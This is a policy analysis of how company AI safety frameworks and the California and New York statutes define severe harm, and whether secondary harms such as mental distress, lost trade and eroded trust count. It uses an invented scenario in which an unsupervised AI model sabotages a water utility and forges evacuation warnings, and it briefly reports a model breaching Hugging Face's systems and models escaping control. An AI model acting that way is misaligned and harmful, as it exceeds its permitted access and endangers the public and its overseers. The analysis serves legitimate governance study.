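# Counting secondary societal harms in AI risk severity thresholds

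## Severity thresholds and the difference between direct and secondary harm

A severity threshold is the amount of harm at which an outcome counts as severe or catastrophic under a safety framework or a law. Companies that build advanced AI models use these thresholds to decide which dangers get their strictest precautions, and lawmakers use them to decide which dangers a statute covers. The usual units are deaths, injuries and money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, treats harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

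Disasters also cause secondary harm. People who escape unhurt may sleep badly for months, customers may avoid a town that is safe, and residents may stop believing what their water company tells them. A threshold such as "thousands of deaths" doesn't specify whether any of these harms count.

The first frontier AI frameworks appeared in late 2023, and by June 2025 more than a dozen companies had published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It considers the frameworks most useful for dangers with four features: the model adds something that existing tools do not, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. Companies handle other risks through their ordinary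 policies, so the definition of "severe" helps determine which risks the frameworks cover.

### From severity to safeguards

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how to derive capability thresholds from decisions about acceptable risk. A company or regulator first chooses which kinds of harm are in scope and how much risk of them it will accept. Analysts then build threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to a particular harm, and use them to work out how capable a model would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. That level becomes the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it must have extra safeguards.

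Risk in this scheme depends on both severity and likelihood. One of its examples is a limit on cybercrime: the likelihood that criminals cause an amount X of economic damage may rise by at most Y percentage points once they can use the AI system. The severity threshold specifies both the kind of harm to measure and the amount, X. The kind of harm has to be chosen first, and that choice is the issue here.

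Developers rely mostly on capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers have little historical data from which to estimate how likely an AI disaster is, but they can test whether a model gives clear instructions for making a dangerous pathogen.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two levels. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this threshold required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company had significantly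 strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

The trigger here was an ability. Nobody needed to count casualties at that stage, because OpenAI had settled what it meant by severe harm when it wrote the framework. By the time a threshold bites, the judgment about which harms matter is well out of sight, and sometimes the company never stated it fully in the first place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company frameworks against a list of criteria, gave OpenAI 50% for defining its risk tolerance in words, on the ground that the descriptions attached to the Critical thresholds only imply which outcomes are unacceptable. (The text may not last much longer: OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

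Suppose a company counts only deaths and property damage. Its analysts look for paths to those outcomes, so they write no threat model for a path that ends in mass panic and a month of empty shops. Without a threat model, they have no reason to set a capability threshold for the abilities involved, such as producing official-looking warnings at scale. Testers then don't measure those abilities, and engineers build no special safeguards against them, even though nobody decided that panic was harmless.

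The Frontier Model Forum notes that analysts may start either from outcomes or from what a model can do, projecting how that might lead to harm. An analyst who starts from capabilities could well find secondary harms that were left out, such as the empty shops. But those harms would still have to pass a severity test. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five criteria: the path to harm is plausible, tests can measure the capability, the harm would be severe as the company defines it, the outcome is new, and the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy.

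Omitting secondary harm from a severity threshold matters less than it may seem in two situations. If an attack would kill thousands of people as well as cause panic, safeguards that prevent the deaths also prevent the panic. Harm that falls outside the threshold can also be addressed elsewhere. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI's wider safety work deals with many lesser harms and that the company handles persuasion outside the framework. But harm outside the threshold doesn't trigger the strict obligation to hold a model back until safeguards are ready. The gap is therefore largest for events that cause modest direct harm but extensive secondary harm.

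### Two routes to harm

The distinction between direct and secondary harm is much older than AI risk frameworks. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) observed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that technical risk assessment typically models death, injury, disease and environmental damage, while accidents also bring liability, higher insurance costs and a loss of confidence in institutions. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and strengthened public opposition to nuclear power.

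Direct harm is death, injury or damage that an event causes through its own physical or technical action. Secondary harm arises from how people, markets and institutions respond to the event. Three kinds of secondary harm matter for severity thresholds.

A psychosocial casualty is a person who suffers lasting distress or mental illness, or needs care, because of an event that did not physically injure them. Fright that passes within a day does not count as lasting distress.

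Economic disruption is output and income lost through interruption, avoidance or fear. It excludes the value of damaged property, such as a ruined pump. A restaurant that loses customers because they distrust the tap water has suffered economic disruption, even if nothing in the building is broken. Such losses can persist after the fear has gone. Decision Research's *Estimating the Impact of a Terrorist Attack on an Urban Area* describes large economic ripple effects, such as reduced regional output, that often continue after the public and the media have stopped paying attention.

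Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on bodies such as governments, utilities, courts and health services. Its loss is the hardest of the three to call a harm. Bearth and Siegrist, in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, object to the habit of treating public trust as always in deficit, and they use the effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on trust in nuclear energy as a case study. Their caution applies when an attack hits a utility that has neglected its defences for years, because customers who then trust it less have learned something true about it.

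These three kinds are only some of the secondary impacts of an accident. Kasperson and colleagues also list political pressure, changes in regulation and new training requirements for emergency staff. These consequences are often expensive, but some of them, such as better training, are not really damage. A severity threshold should count losses, so a list of every consequence of an event is too broad.

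Indirect deaths have features of both direct and secondary harm. Someone who dies in a road crash while fleeing a chemical leak loses their life just as someone who breathed the gas does, but the death results from a reaction to the leak. Kasperson and colleagues allow for this in general terms when they say that behaviour after an event may raise or lower the physical risk itself. Severity thresholds are usually defined by what people lose (lives, health, money), but whether harm is direct or secondary depends on how the loss happens. A threshold defined only in terms of "deaths" therefore leaves open whether the road crash counts.

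### An invented case: the water utility

In a hypothetical case, an AI model acting without human supervision disables a regional water utility and issues forged official warnings to the public. The water system's failure kills 12 people, seriously injures 30 and causes $300 million in property damage. Many residents flee or stay at home, and customers and suppliers keep away. Ten people die on the roads, 9,000 suffer lasting distress, local businesses lose $2.5 billion in trade, and trust in the utility falls by 10 points.

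| What is lost | Direct harm | Secondary harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 12 deaths | 10 deaths on the roads |
| Physical health | 30 serious injuries | none recorded |
| Mental health | none recorded | 9,000 people with lasting distress |
| Money | $300 million of property damage | $2.5 billion of lost trade |
| Trust in the utility | none recorded | 10-point fall |

A forged warning harms people only through what they do after reading it, so its effects are secondary under the definitions above, even when they are easy to foresee. The term "secondary" describes how the harm comes about and does not imply that it is smaller or more excusable.

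### Two opposite errors

An analyst who counts only direct harm in this case records 12 of the 22 deaths and about 11% of the $2.8 billion in financial losses, and leaves out the people in distress and the loss of trust. If a severity threshold were set at $1 billion, property damage alone would fall $700 million short of it, while property damage and lost trade together would be nearly three times the threshold. Kasperson and colleagues made the same criticism of the risk analysis of their day, arguing that it left out higher-order impacts and so "greatly" underestimated the harm from certain events.

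A company can't account for secondary harm just by lowering its threshold for direct harm, such as property damage, because the ratio between the two varies. Kasperson and colleagues found that indirect impacts frequently depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether people think the responsible institutions were adequate, whether they can blame someone, and whether they consider the handling fair. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) adds that events people dread or poorly understand are especially prone to such effects, and that distrust of institutions plays an important part in amplifying them. The radiation released at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, yet the secondary harm was enormous. Indoor radon, by contrast, is a well-documented hazard that the public largely ignores.

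Radon also gives a reason to be wary of counting public reactions, because severity then depends partly on the public's mood. A deadly hazard that alarms few people may score below a frightening near miss. Counting direct harm in full, whatever the reaction, limits how far such hazards are underrated. But nothing obvious limits how much secondary harm can be added, because almost any large event disrupts some trade and worries some people. If a payment network fails for an afternoon and 50 million people lose $20 each, the loss is $1 billion, and the outage reaches the same hypothetical threshold as a disaster without injuring anyone. A threshold that so many events cross no longer picks out the ones that need special treatment. OpenAI defends its own high threshold on this ground, as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size.

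In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both errors. They discuss system safety, the engineering discipline that developed around nuclear plants and aircraft, and argue that its traditional focus on physical harm is too narrow for AI. But they also resist calls to add systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. These harms build up slowly and depend on political decisions, culture and economic structures, so safety engineers have no workable way to identify and estimate the risk. Including them would also make the concept of safety too broad. Fearnley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who remarked after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

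They propose adding only psychological harm, which they define broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including passing frustration. They rely on the later judgment of what risk is acceptable to screen out trivial cases. Defining harm broadly and screening later suits an engineer assessing one product, but it works badly for a severity threshold. A threshold adds up the people harmed, so a few million frustrated users would far outweigh 9,000 people who are still ill a year later. Most of their examples also concern people harmed by using an AI system, such as teenagers talking with chatbots, so the argument applies to bystanders of a disaster only by analogy.

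In the water utility case, their line would include the 9,000 but exclude the $2.5 billion and the 10 points of trust, since they assign economic and political harms to the broader field of AI ethics. Excluding the lost trade seems hasty. Their case against counting systemic harms rests largely on the difficulty of measuring them, and a month of missing sales in one region is much easier to measure than the erosion of democratic norms. Lost trust is closer to the harms they had in mind.

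## What company safety frameworks count as severe harm

OpenAI has two severity thresholds in force at once. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, sets it at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the first threshold is about 40 times higher for lives and 200 times higher for money.

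OpenAI acknowledges that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from its newer document, because the framework reflects the company's own changing practice while the newer document is built around legal duties. When it announced the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

A harm threshold of 50 deaths should lead to stricter capability thresholds than one of thousands, because a weaker model could cause that much harm. But the capability thresholds in OpenAI's two frameworks are nearly the same. The top cybersecurity tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold almost word for word, and the tier below closely tracks the High threshold. The tiers for biological and chemical weapons match in the same way.

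OpenAI probably wrote its capability thresholds first and carried them over, since its announcement describes the new document as applying relevant parts of the existing approach. Either way, Koessler and colleagues present capability thresholds as derived from the level of harm accepted, but in practice the link is loose. The two documents differ more in the risks they cover. The newer one includes harmful manipulation, which the older one leaves out, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. So which harms count may matter more than the exact number attached to them.

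The *Preparedness Framework* definition dates from April 2025, although most of the framework goes back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for the rewrite that concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, but it announces no new definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still sorts the model's dangerous capabilities into the 2025 version's three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

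### Definitions without a number

Anthropic sets no figure for severe harm. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes "catastrophic risk" as the risk of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI. Its two examples are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company declines to adopt any statutory definition and addresses legal thresholds in separate compliance documents.

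The second example covers more than deaths and financial losses. A collapse of the international payments system could qualify, and perhaps so could a collapse of confidence in governments across many countries. But the words "fundamental" and "global" set a very high threshold, so Anthropic's wording is nearly useless for judging an event in one region, whatever kind of harm it causes.

Anthropic is more specific about weapons. One of its capability thresholds concerns AI systems that could substitute for the few hundred or so specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. These weapons could cause events with "consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The word "consequences" matters because the pandemic killed millions of people and also closed schools, emptied city centres, and left many people lonely or ill with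 anxiety. Using the whole pandemic as a yardstick therefore counts, intentionally or not, secondary harm as well as deaths.

COVID-19 is hard to use as a measure of harm, though. Analysts can't say how many deaths a weapon would have to cause to be comparable if it caused twice the economic disruption of COVID-19, or whether an attack that frightened the world but killed few people would qualify. The comparison also applies only to new weapons. For known ones, Anthropic refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and gives no comparison.

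Two of Anthropic's other thresholds also don't depend on a number of deaths. One concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage and permanently raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The other concerns systems that could automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where rapid progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. A sudden shift in power between states harms people largely through how governments respond, so much of that harm would be secondary by the definitions used here. Anthropic treats it as grounds for its strongest recommendations.

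Because this definition is flexible, two careful analysts could disagree about what qualifies. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its recommendations. They rely on arguments for safety rather than tests fixed in advance, so developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Its remedy is partly a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including the criteria it used to choose which threats to assess. Since the definition doesn't settle whether mass panic or lost trust counts, readers can check these reports to see whether Anthropic considered them.

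Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm but quantifies neither, so an outsider can't tell which one a particular disaster would count as. The *Risk Management Framework* of Elon Musk's xAI (August 2025) concentrated on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. The dollar figure is close to the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds.

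### Excluded, or just unmentioned

Whether a definition excludes the harms it doesn't mention often depends on small connecting words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* introduces its definition with "we mean" and then gives two kinds of loss. That reads as a complete list, which would exclude any harm that fits neither kind. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "including" before the 50 deaths and the $1 billion, and Anthropic uses "such as", so both leave room for other harms. The table applies this reading to six kinds of harm.

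| Kind of harm | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Counted: "death" of thousands | Counted: "greater than 50 fatalities" | Counted at extreme scale: "existential threats" |
| Physical injury | Counted if "grave" | Unclear: figure covers only "fatalities" | Unclear: definition doesn't mention injury |
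| Mental injury | Unclear: "grave injury" | Unclear: definition doesn't mention it | Unclear: "consequences" like those of COVID-19 |
| Property damage | Counted: "economic damage" | Counted: "property damages" | Unclear: "catastrophic damages" |
| Wider economic loss | Counted: "economic damage" | Unclear: "property damages or losses" | Unclear: "destabilization of global systems" |
| Loss of trust | Excluded: neither injury nor "economic damage" | Unclear: lists risks that "undermine democratic processes" | Unclear: "destabilization of global systems" |

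Only one cell is marked "excluded", and that exclusion is only implied. None of the three definitions expressly rules out psychological injury, lost trade or lost trust, though they plainly rule out small harms. This evidence does not show that companies have decided to ignore secondary harm. It is at least as likely that the drafters were thinking about pandemics and cyberattacks, chose convenient units, and never considered secondary harm.

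"Economic damage" in the *Preparedness Framework* is the clearest case of a secondary harm that counts. The phrase ordinarily covers lost income and output as well as broken equipment, so large enough economic disruption would qualify. OpenAI doesn't say this explicitly, and the phrase could be read more narrowly, but OpenAI could easily have specified property damage if that was all it meant to count.

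The phrase "arising from a single incident" in the *Frontier Governance Framework* suggests that indirect deaths count, because a fatal crash during an evacuation arises from the incident that caused the evacuation. The same phrase makes accumulated harm harder to count. If forged notices cause $50 million of losses in each of 40 towns over two years, the total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold unless someone can show that the forgeries were part of one campaign.

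OpenAI also mentions secondary harm outside its definitions. It says that if a model let experts create a highly dangerous new biological threat, the result could be millions of deaths and a significant disruption of public life. Millions of deaths would cross any threshold on their own, so the disruption helps describe the threat but does not affect the decision.

### The water utility under two definitions

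On a conventional reading of the *Preparedness Framework*, the invented attack on a water utility falls far short of severe harm. It kills 22 people and seriously injures 30, while the threshold is thousands. The combined loss of property and trade is $2.8 billion, or 1.4% of the $200 billion threshold, so counting the lost trade doesn't change the result.

The phrase "grave injury" could reverse that conclusion. If the lasting distress of 9,000 residents counts as grave injury, the total rises from 52 people to 9,052 and the attack is severe. Even if only a quarter of them were ill enough to qualify, the total would be 2,302 and the attack would still be severe. OpenAI almost certainly didn't intend this result, but its definition doesn't limit the term to physical injury, and many doctors would say that a person who can't work or leave the house for a year has suffered a grave injury.

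Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the attack causes at most 22 deaths, which is below the threshold of 50 under any count, and the figures don't include injuries. The result depends instead on whether "property" in "property damages or losses" modifies both nouns. If it does, only the $300 million of property damage counts, and the attack falls well below the $1 billion threshold. If "losses" stands alone, the total is $2.8 billion, nearly three times the threshold.

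The 9,000 people in distress could determine whether the harm counts as severe under one definition, and the lost trade could do so under the other, but neither company document is clear enough to confirm this. The 10-point fall in trust can't affect the result under the *Preparedness Framework*, because the definition doesn't cover it. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, someone could argue for including it, but there is no figure to compare it against.

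The utility might still be protected even if the attack's harm fell below a severity threshold. A model that can break into a reasonably well-defended system from start to finish has reached OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model, however small the particular attack. But if the utility's defences were poor, a weaker model below the High threshold might be able to break in. And the forged warnings, which caused most of the secondary harm, require no hacking ability beyond access to a channel that residents trust.

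### OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk

Severity is one of five criteria that a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it with regular testing and prepared safeguards. OpenAI based these criteria in part on a framework from Meta.

A risk is plausible if analysts can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It is measurable if testers can build evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm. It is severe if a plausible threat model in the area leads to harm above the severity threshold. It is net new if that kind of attacker could not have caused the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021. The last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", is met if people feel the harm at once or nobody can feasibly put it right.

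Secondary harm can meet most of these criteria. One person sending a million households a convincing official notice tailored to each address, for a few hundred dollars, may be new, even though people forged such notices long before 2021. The measurability criterion is harder to meet. Testers can check whether a model writes a believable evacuation order, but how many people would act on it depends on the local news, the weather, and what happened the last time the sirens went off.

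The last criterion weighs most against slow social harm. Suppose that forged warnings become common over several years, and people gradually stop believing real ones. The harm is not sudden, and it is not obviously irreversible, because a government could introduce a secure alert system and regain people's trust. The harm therefore fails both halves of the test, even if the eventual damage is enormous.

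Secondary harms that happen faster fit OpenAI's "immediately" criterion better. Shoppers desert a town within hours of an alarm, so the lost trade is immediate, and so is the distress of parents who believe their children have drunk poisoned water. The illness that follows may last for years, but it starts at once, and the criterion doesn't require the harm to end quickly. OpenAI doesn't specify how many days count as "immediately", which leaves some room for judgment in borderline cases.

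A decent reason for the criterion is that strict precautions before release make most sense when a company couldn't step in afterwards. If a harm grows slowly, people have time to notice it and change the product or the law, and holding back a useful model may do more harm than releasing it. But this argument assumes that someone is watching for the harm. A gradual loss of trust is easy to miss, and by the time a survey reveals it, the AI model will be one of many possible causes.

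OpenAI includes AI self-improvement among its three tracked categories, even though the resulting harm is hard to specify. It justifies the choice by pointing to a rapid acceleration of AI research that would be hard to follow, might be impossible to undo, and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. It gives no estimate of deaths or financial losses. A vaguely defined harm can therefore qualify if the company believes it may be irreversible. The best argument for covering lost trust would be to show that trust doesn't return once it falls past a certain point.

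Great severity isn't enough either. OpenAI thinks nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it has placed both in a lower tier called "Research Categories", partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. That tier is for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. OpenAI put persuasion, whose effects are often slow and social, in neither tier.

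### Why the companies keep the bar high

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend a narrow scope as a way to stay focused. OpenAI argues that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and that being especially careful with those lets people enjoy the benefits of the rest. Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand to meet all of the company's obligations.

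The events of August 2026 show how burdensome the strictest treatment can be. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It did so after one of its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. If a large payment outage could cross a severity threshold, a company would face such burdens often or be tempted to weaken what the threshold requires.

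Companies address harms below the severity threshold through other policies. Anthropic cites its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and its research on societal impacts. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI addresses persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and monitoring for violations after release.

These policies mostly work after the fact, since a company usually enforces its terms of service against a customer who has already broken them. In the water utility case there may be no such customer, because the model acted without human supervision. Monitoring might still catch the model partway through and give the company a second chance to prevent the harm, but it wouldn't show that the model was safe to release.

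A company could also impose lighter duties for moderate harm instead of choosing between full precautions and none. OpenAI's first framework, which graded capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, could have been a starting point. Those grades described what a model could do rather than how much damage would follow, so they would have needed adapting. The 2025 version kept only high and critical, which leaves less room for graded duties. OpenAI explained that the lower two levels had played no part in how it ran the process.

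Outside critics have focused on what happens once a model reaches a capability threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company hadn't specified its response to Critical capabilities and gave no details of the tests it would use to detect dangerous ones. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, and the framework called for halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The objection about OpenAI's response still applied in August 2026, when Astra approached that level and the company had not yet made the update. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 50% for its account of unacceptable outcomes, which points to a similar weakness in its definition of harm.

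Both companies have also qualified what they must do when a risk is severe. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that it admits doing so, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Classifying secondary harms as severe would therefore secure less protection now than it would have under Anthropic's original commitment.

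Company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. A definition of severe harm that a company drafted for its own use, without considering psychological injury or lost trade, can therefore shape what a legislature requires of everyone.

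## What laws and official codes count as severe harm

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines that risk partly by how much harm a model could help cause.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on, use of or release of the model must be able to contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion of damaged or lost property. All of that harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful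 human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to describe the capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk, so the company's thresholds depend directly on the legal severity threshold. The law relies on disclosure and on fines of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but it doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model.

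The definition of catastrophic risk also affects what developers must report after a disaster. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and these include any harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true. Some other incidents count regardless of the size of the harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person dies as a result, although the toll is far below 50.

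### The water utility under SB 53

In the hypothetical attack on the water utility, the model disables the system without human supervision. SB 53 lists this kind of cyberattack, so whether it meets the law's threshold depends on how much harm it causes.

| What is counted | Total | Against SB 53's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths and serious injuries | 42 people | Falls short |
| The same, plus deaths on the roads | 52 people | Passes |
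| The same, plus lasting distress, if that is "serious injury" | 9,052 people | Passes |
| Property damage | $0.3 billion | Falls short |
| The same, plus lost trade, if that is lost property | $2.8 billion | Passes |

SB 53 counts a death and a serious injury equally, so the 12 people killed directly and the 30 badly hurt make 42. The ten road deaths probably count too, which brings the total to 52, just over the threshold. SB 53 does not limit how a death comes about, and a developer needs only to have contributed materially to it. Deaths on crowded roads are also a foreseeable result of a false evacuation order.

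A developer would dispute this. Its lawyers could blame a driver's speeding or the utility's neglected defences, and SB 53 doesn't define a material contribution. Dividing responsibility for such a death is a question of attribution, but the definition doesn't exclude a death merely because it was indirect.

### Whether mental injury is "serious injury"

SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury" either, which matters because the direct toll is so close to the threshold. Counting nine residents with a qualifying mental illness would raise the toll from 42 to 51 and cross the threshold, whether or not the other 8,991 people in distress were counted.

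The wording of SB 53 gives some support to a broad reading of "serious injury". The statute uses "bodily injury" elsewhere, and "serious physical injury" in the rule that requires a report within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger. Courts often presume that different words in one statute have different meanings, which suggests that "serious injury" on its own covers more than physical harm. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes.

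This argument assumes that the drafters chose each phrase carefully, and there is reason to doubt that. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for developers and once for whistleblowers. The whistleblower version covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if it leads to property loss, while the developer version requires death or bodily injury. The difference may be left over from late amendments. A generous reading would also make the threshold very low, since any frightening event in a city could leave 51 people with lasting psychological symptoms.

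The point is unsettled. There is a stronger case for counting a disabling illness than milder distress, as with OpenAI's "grave injury", but SB 53 has no test for distinguishing them.

In practice, descriptions of the threshold tend to omit injury of every kind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, summarised the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although it quoted the full definition two pages later. OpenAI's compliance document likewise refers only to fatalities. A company that plans around deaths alone will never consider whether mental injury qualifies, and in the water utility case it would count 22 people instead of 52.

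### Property, lost trade and share prices

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which is broad but a little circular. Data, patents and money in a bank account are intangible property, so a model that emptied a billion dollars' worth of accounts would meet the law's threshold for property loss.

Lost trade is harder to classify. A restaurant loses property when it throws away food because the water is unsafe, but when customers stay at home it loses sales that it expected and never owned. A cancelled catering contract falls in between, since a right under a contract can be property. For the water utility case to pass the threshold, more than $700 million of the $2.5 billion in lost trade, or 28%, would have to qualify in addition to the property damage.

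The best evidence of what SB 53's drafters meant is their exclusion of "loss of value of equity" (ownership stakes in companies, such as shares) from property damage or loss. The committee's analysis lists this exclusion among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Someone evidently feared that a purely financial loss would otherwise count. If so, the argument goes, other financial losses that the legislators didn't exclude, such as lost trade, still count.

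That inference is weaker than it looks. Shares are property, so legislators needed an express rule to exclude falls in their price. They needed no such rule for future sales if those were never property. On balance, the text weighs against counting ordinary lost sales, but not conclusively.

The equity exclusion itself is sensible. If shares in a $100 billion company fall 2% in an afternoon, its owners lose $2 billion on paper, but they may recover it within days. Without the exclusion, a rumour about a cyberattack could pass the threshold even if no one was hurt and nothing was damaged. Share prices also reflect expected profits, so adding a fall in a company's share value to its lost sales would partly count the same loss twice.

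The exclusion is narrow, though. It doesn't mention house prices, which could fall for years around a reservoir that people no longer trust. The owners would still have to show that a lower price counts as damage or loss, even though their houses would be as sound as before.

### One incident and three kinds of conduct

The single-incident requirement also limits which secondary harms count. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Those deaths might not arise from one incident, so an employee might have no protection for reporting the danger.

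The rule, like the same phrase in OpenAI's compliance document, covers harm that spreads from one event, such as months of lost trade, but not gradual damage with no clear beginning. This restriction has an administrative use, because an incident report to the state must include a date, and a slow decline in trust has no specific date.

The list of conduct is even more restrictive, with only four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretences. It would therefore cover a model that tricked people out of a billion dollars on its own initiative, but it does not include manipulation as such.

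Suppose the model in the water utility case did not tamper with the water system and only sent forged evacuation orders by ordinary email. That is neither a cyberattack in the usual sense nor theft. Even if 500 people died on the roads, the event would probably fall outside the definition, unless the model had escaped its developer's control or the same act by a person would have been murder.

Deaths caused by the forged warnings may count after all if the warnings accompany a hack. SB 53 requires the harm to arise from an incident involving listed conduct, but it doesn't clearly require the harm to arise from the conduct itself. If the hack and the warnings form one incident, the road deaths can be added to those from the water failure. A developer might argue that these were two separate incidents, and SB 53 doesn't define "incident" either.

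SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on whether a person directed the model. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a person instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk is not catastrophic under SB 53, however large the attack. The residents of the invented region would suffer the same harm whether a criminal gang directed the model or it acted on its own, but the law would apply differently.

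SB 53 also excludes risks from information a model provides if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Legislators added this exclusion, like the one for equity, in response to opponents. The exclusion matters for secondary harm because true information can also cause panic. It would probably apply if a model accurately summarised a published report of contamination and residents fled the town. It probably wouldn't cover a forged warning, because the false message would be new even if it copied an existing style and letterhead.

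### New York's change of threshold

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still showed that date when the publisher checked it in November 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes that version as closer to California's law in some key definitions.

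The New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, with the same 50 people, the same $1 billion, the same single incident and the same three kinds of conduct. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that rewrote the earlier law, contains the equity exclusion. The water utility case therefore has the same result in both states, and the same questions remain open.

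The earlier version instead tested for "critical harm". As CounselStack reproduces it, the test required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". The water utility attack, with 52 casualties, would have fallen well short of the first threshold. The lost trade would have been more likely to count than it is now, because "rights in money" fits lost income more naturally than the current wording about lost property does. The amendment roughly halved the number of casualties needed, but may have narrowed what counts as financial loss.

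The New York State Legislature's March 2025 draft also covered more kinds of conduct than the final version. It applied when a model acted with limited human intervention and did something that, if done by a person, would be a penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Knowingly raising a false public alarm could well be such a crime, so forged warnings alone might have been enough under the draft, though they probably aren't under the final list of four crimes.

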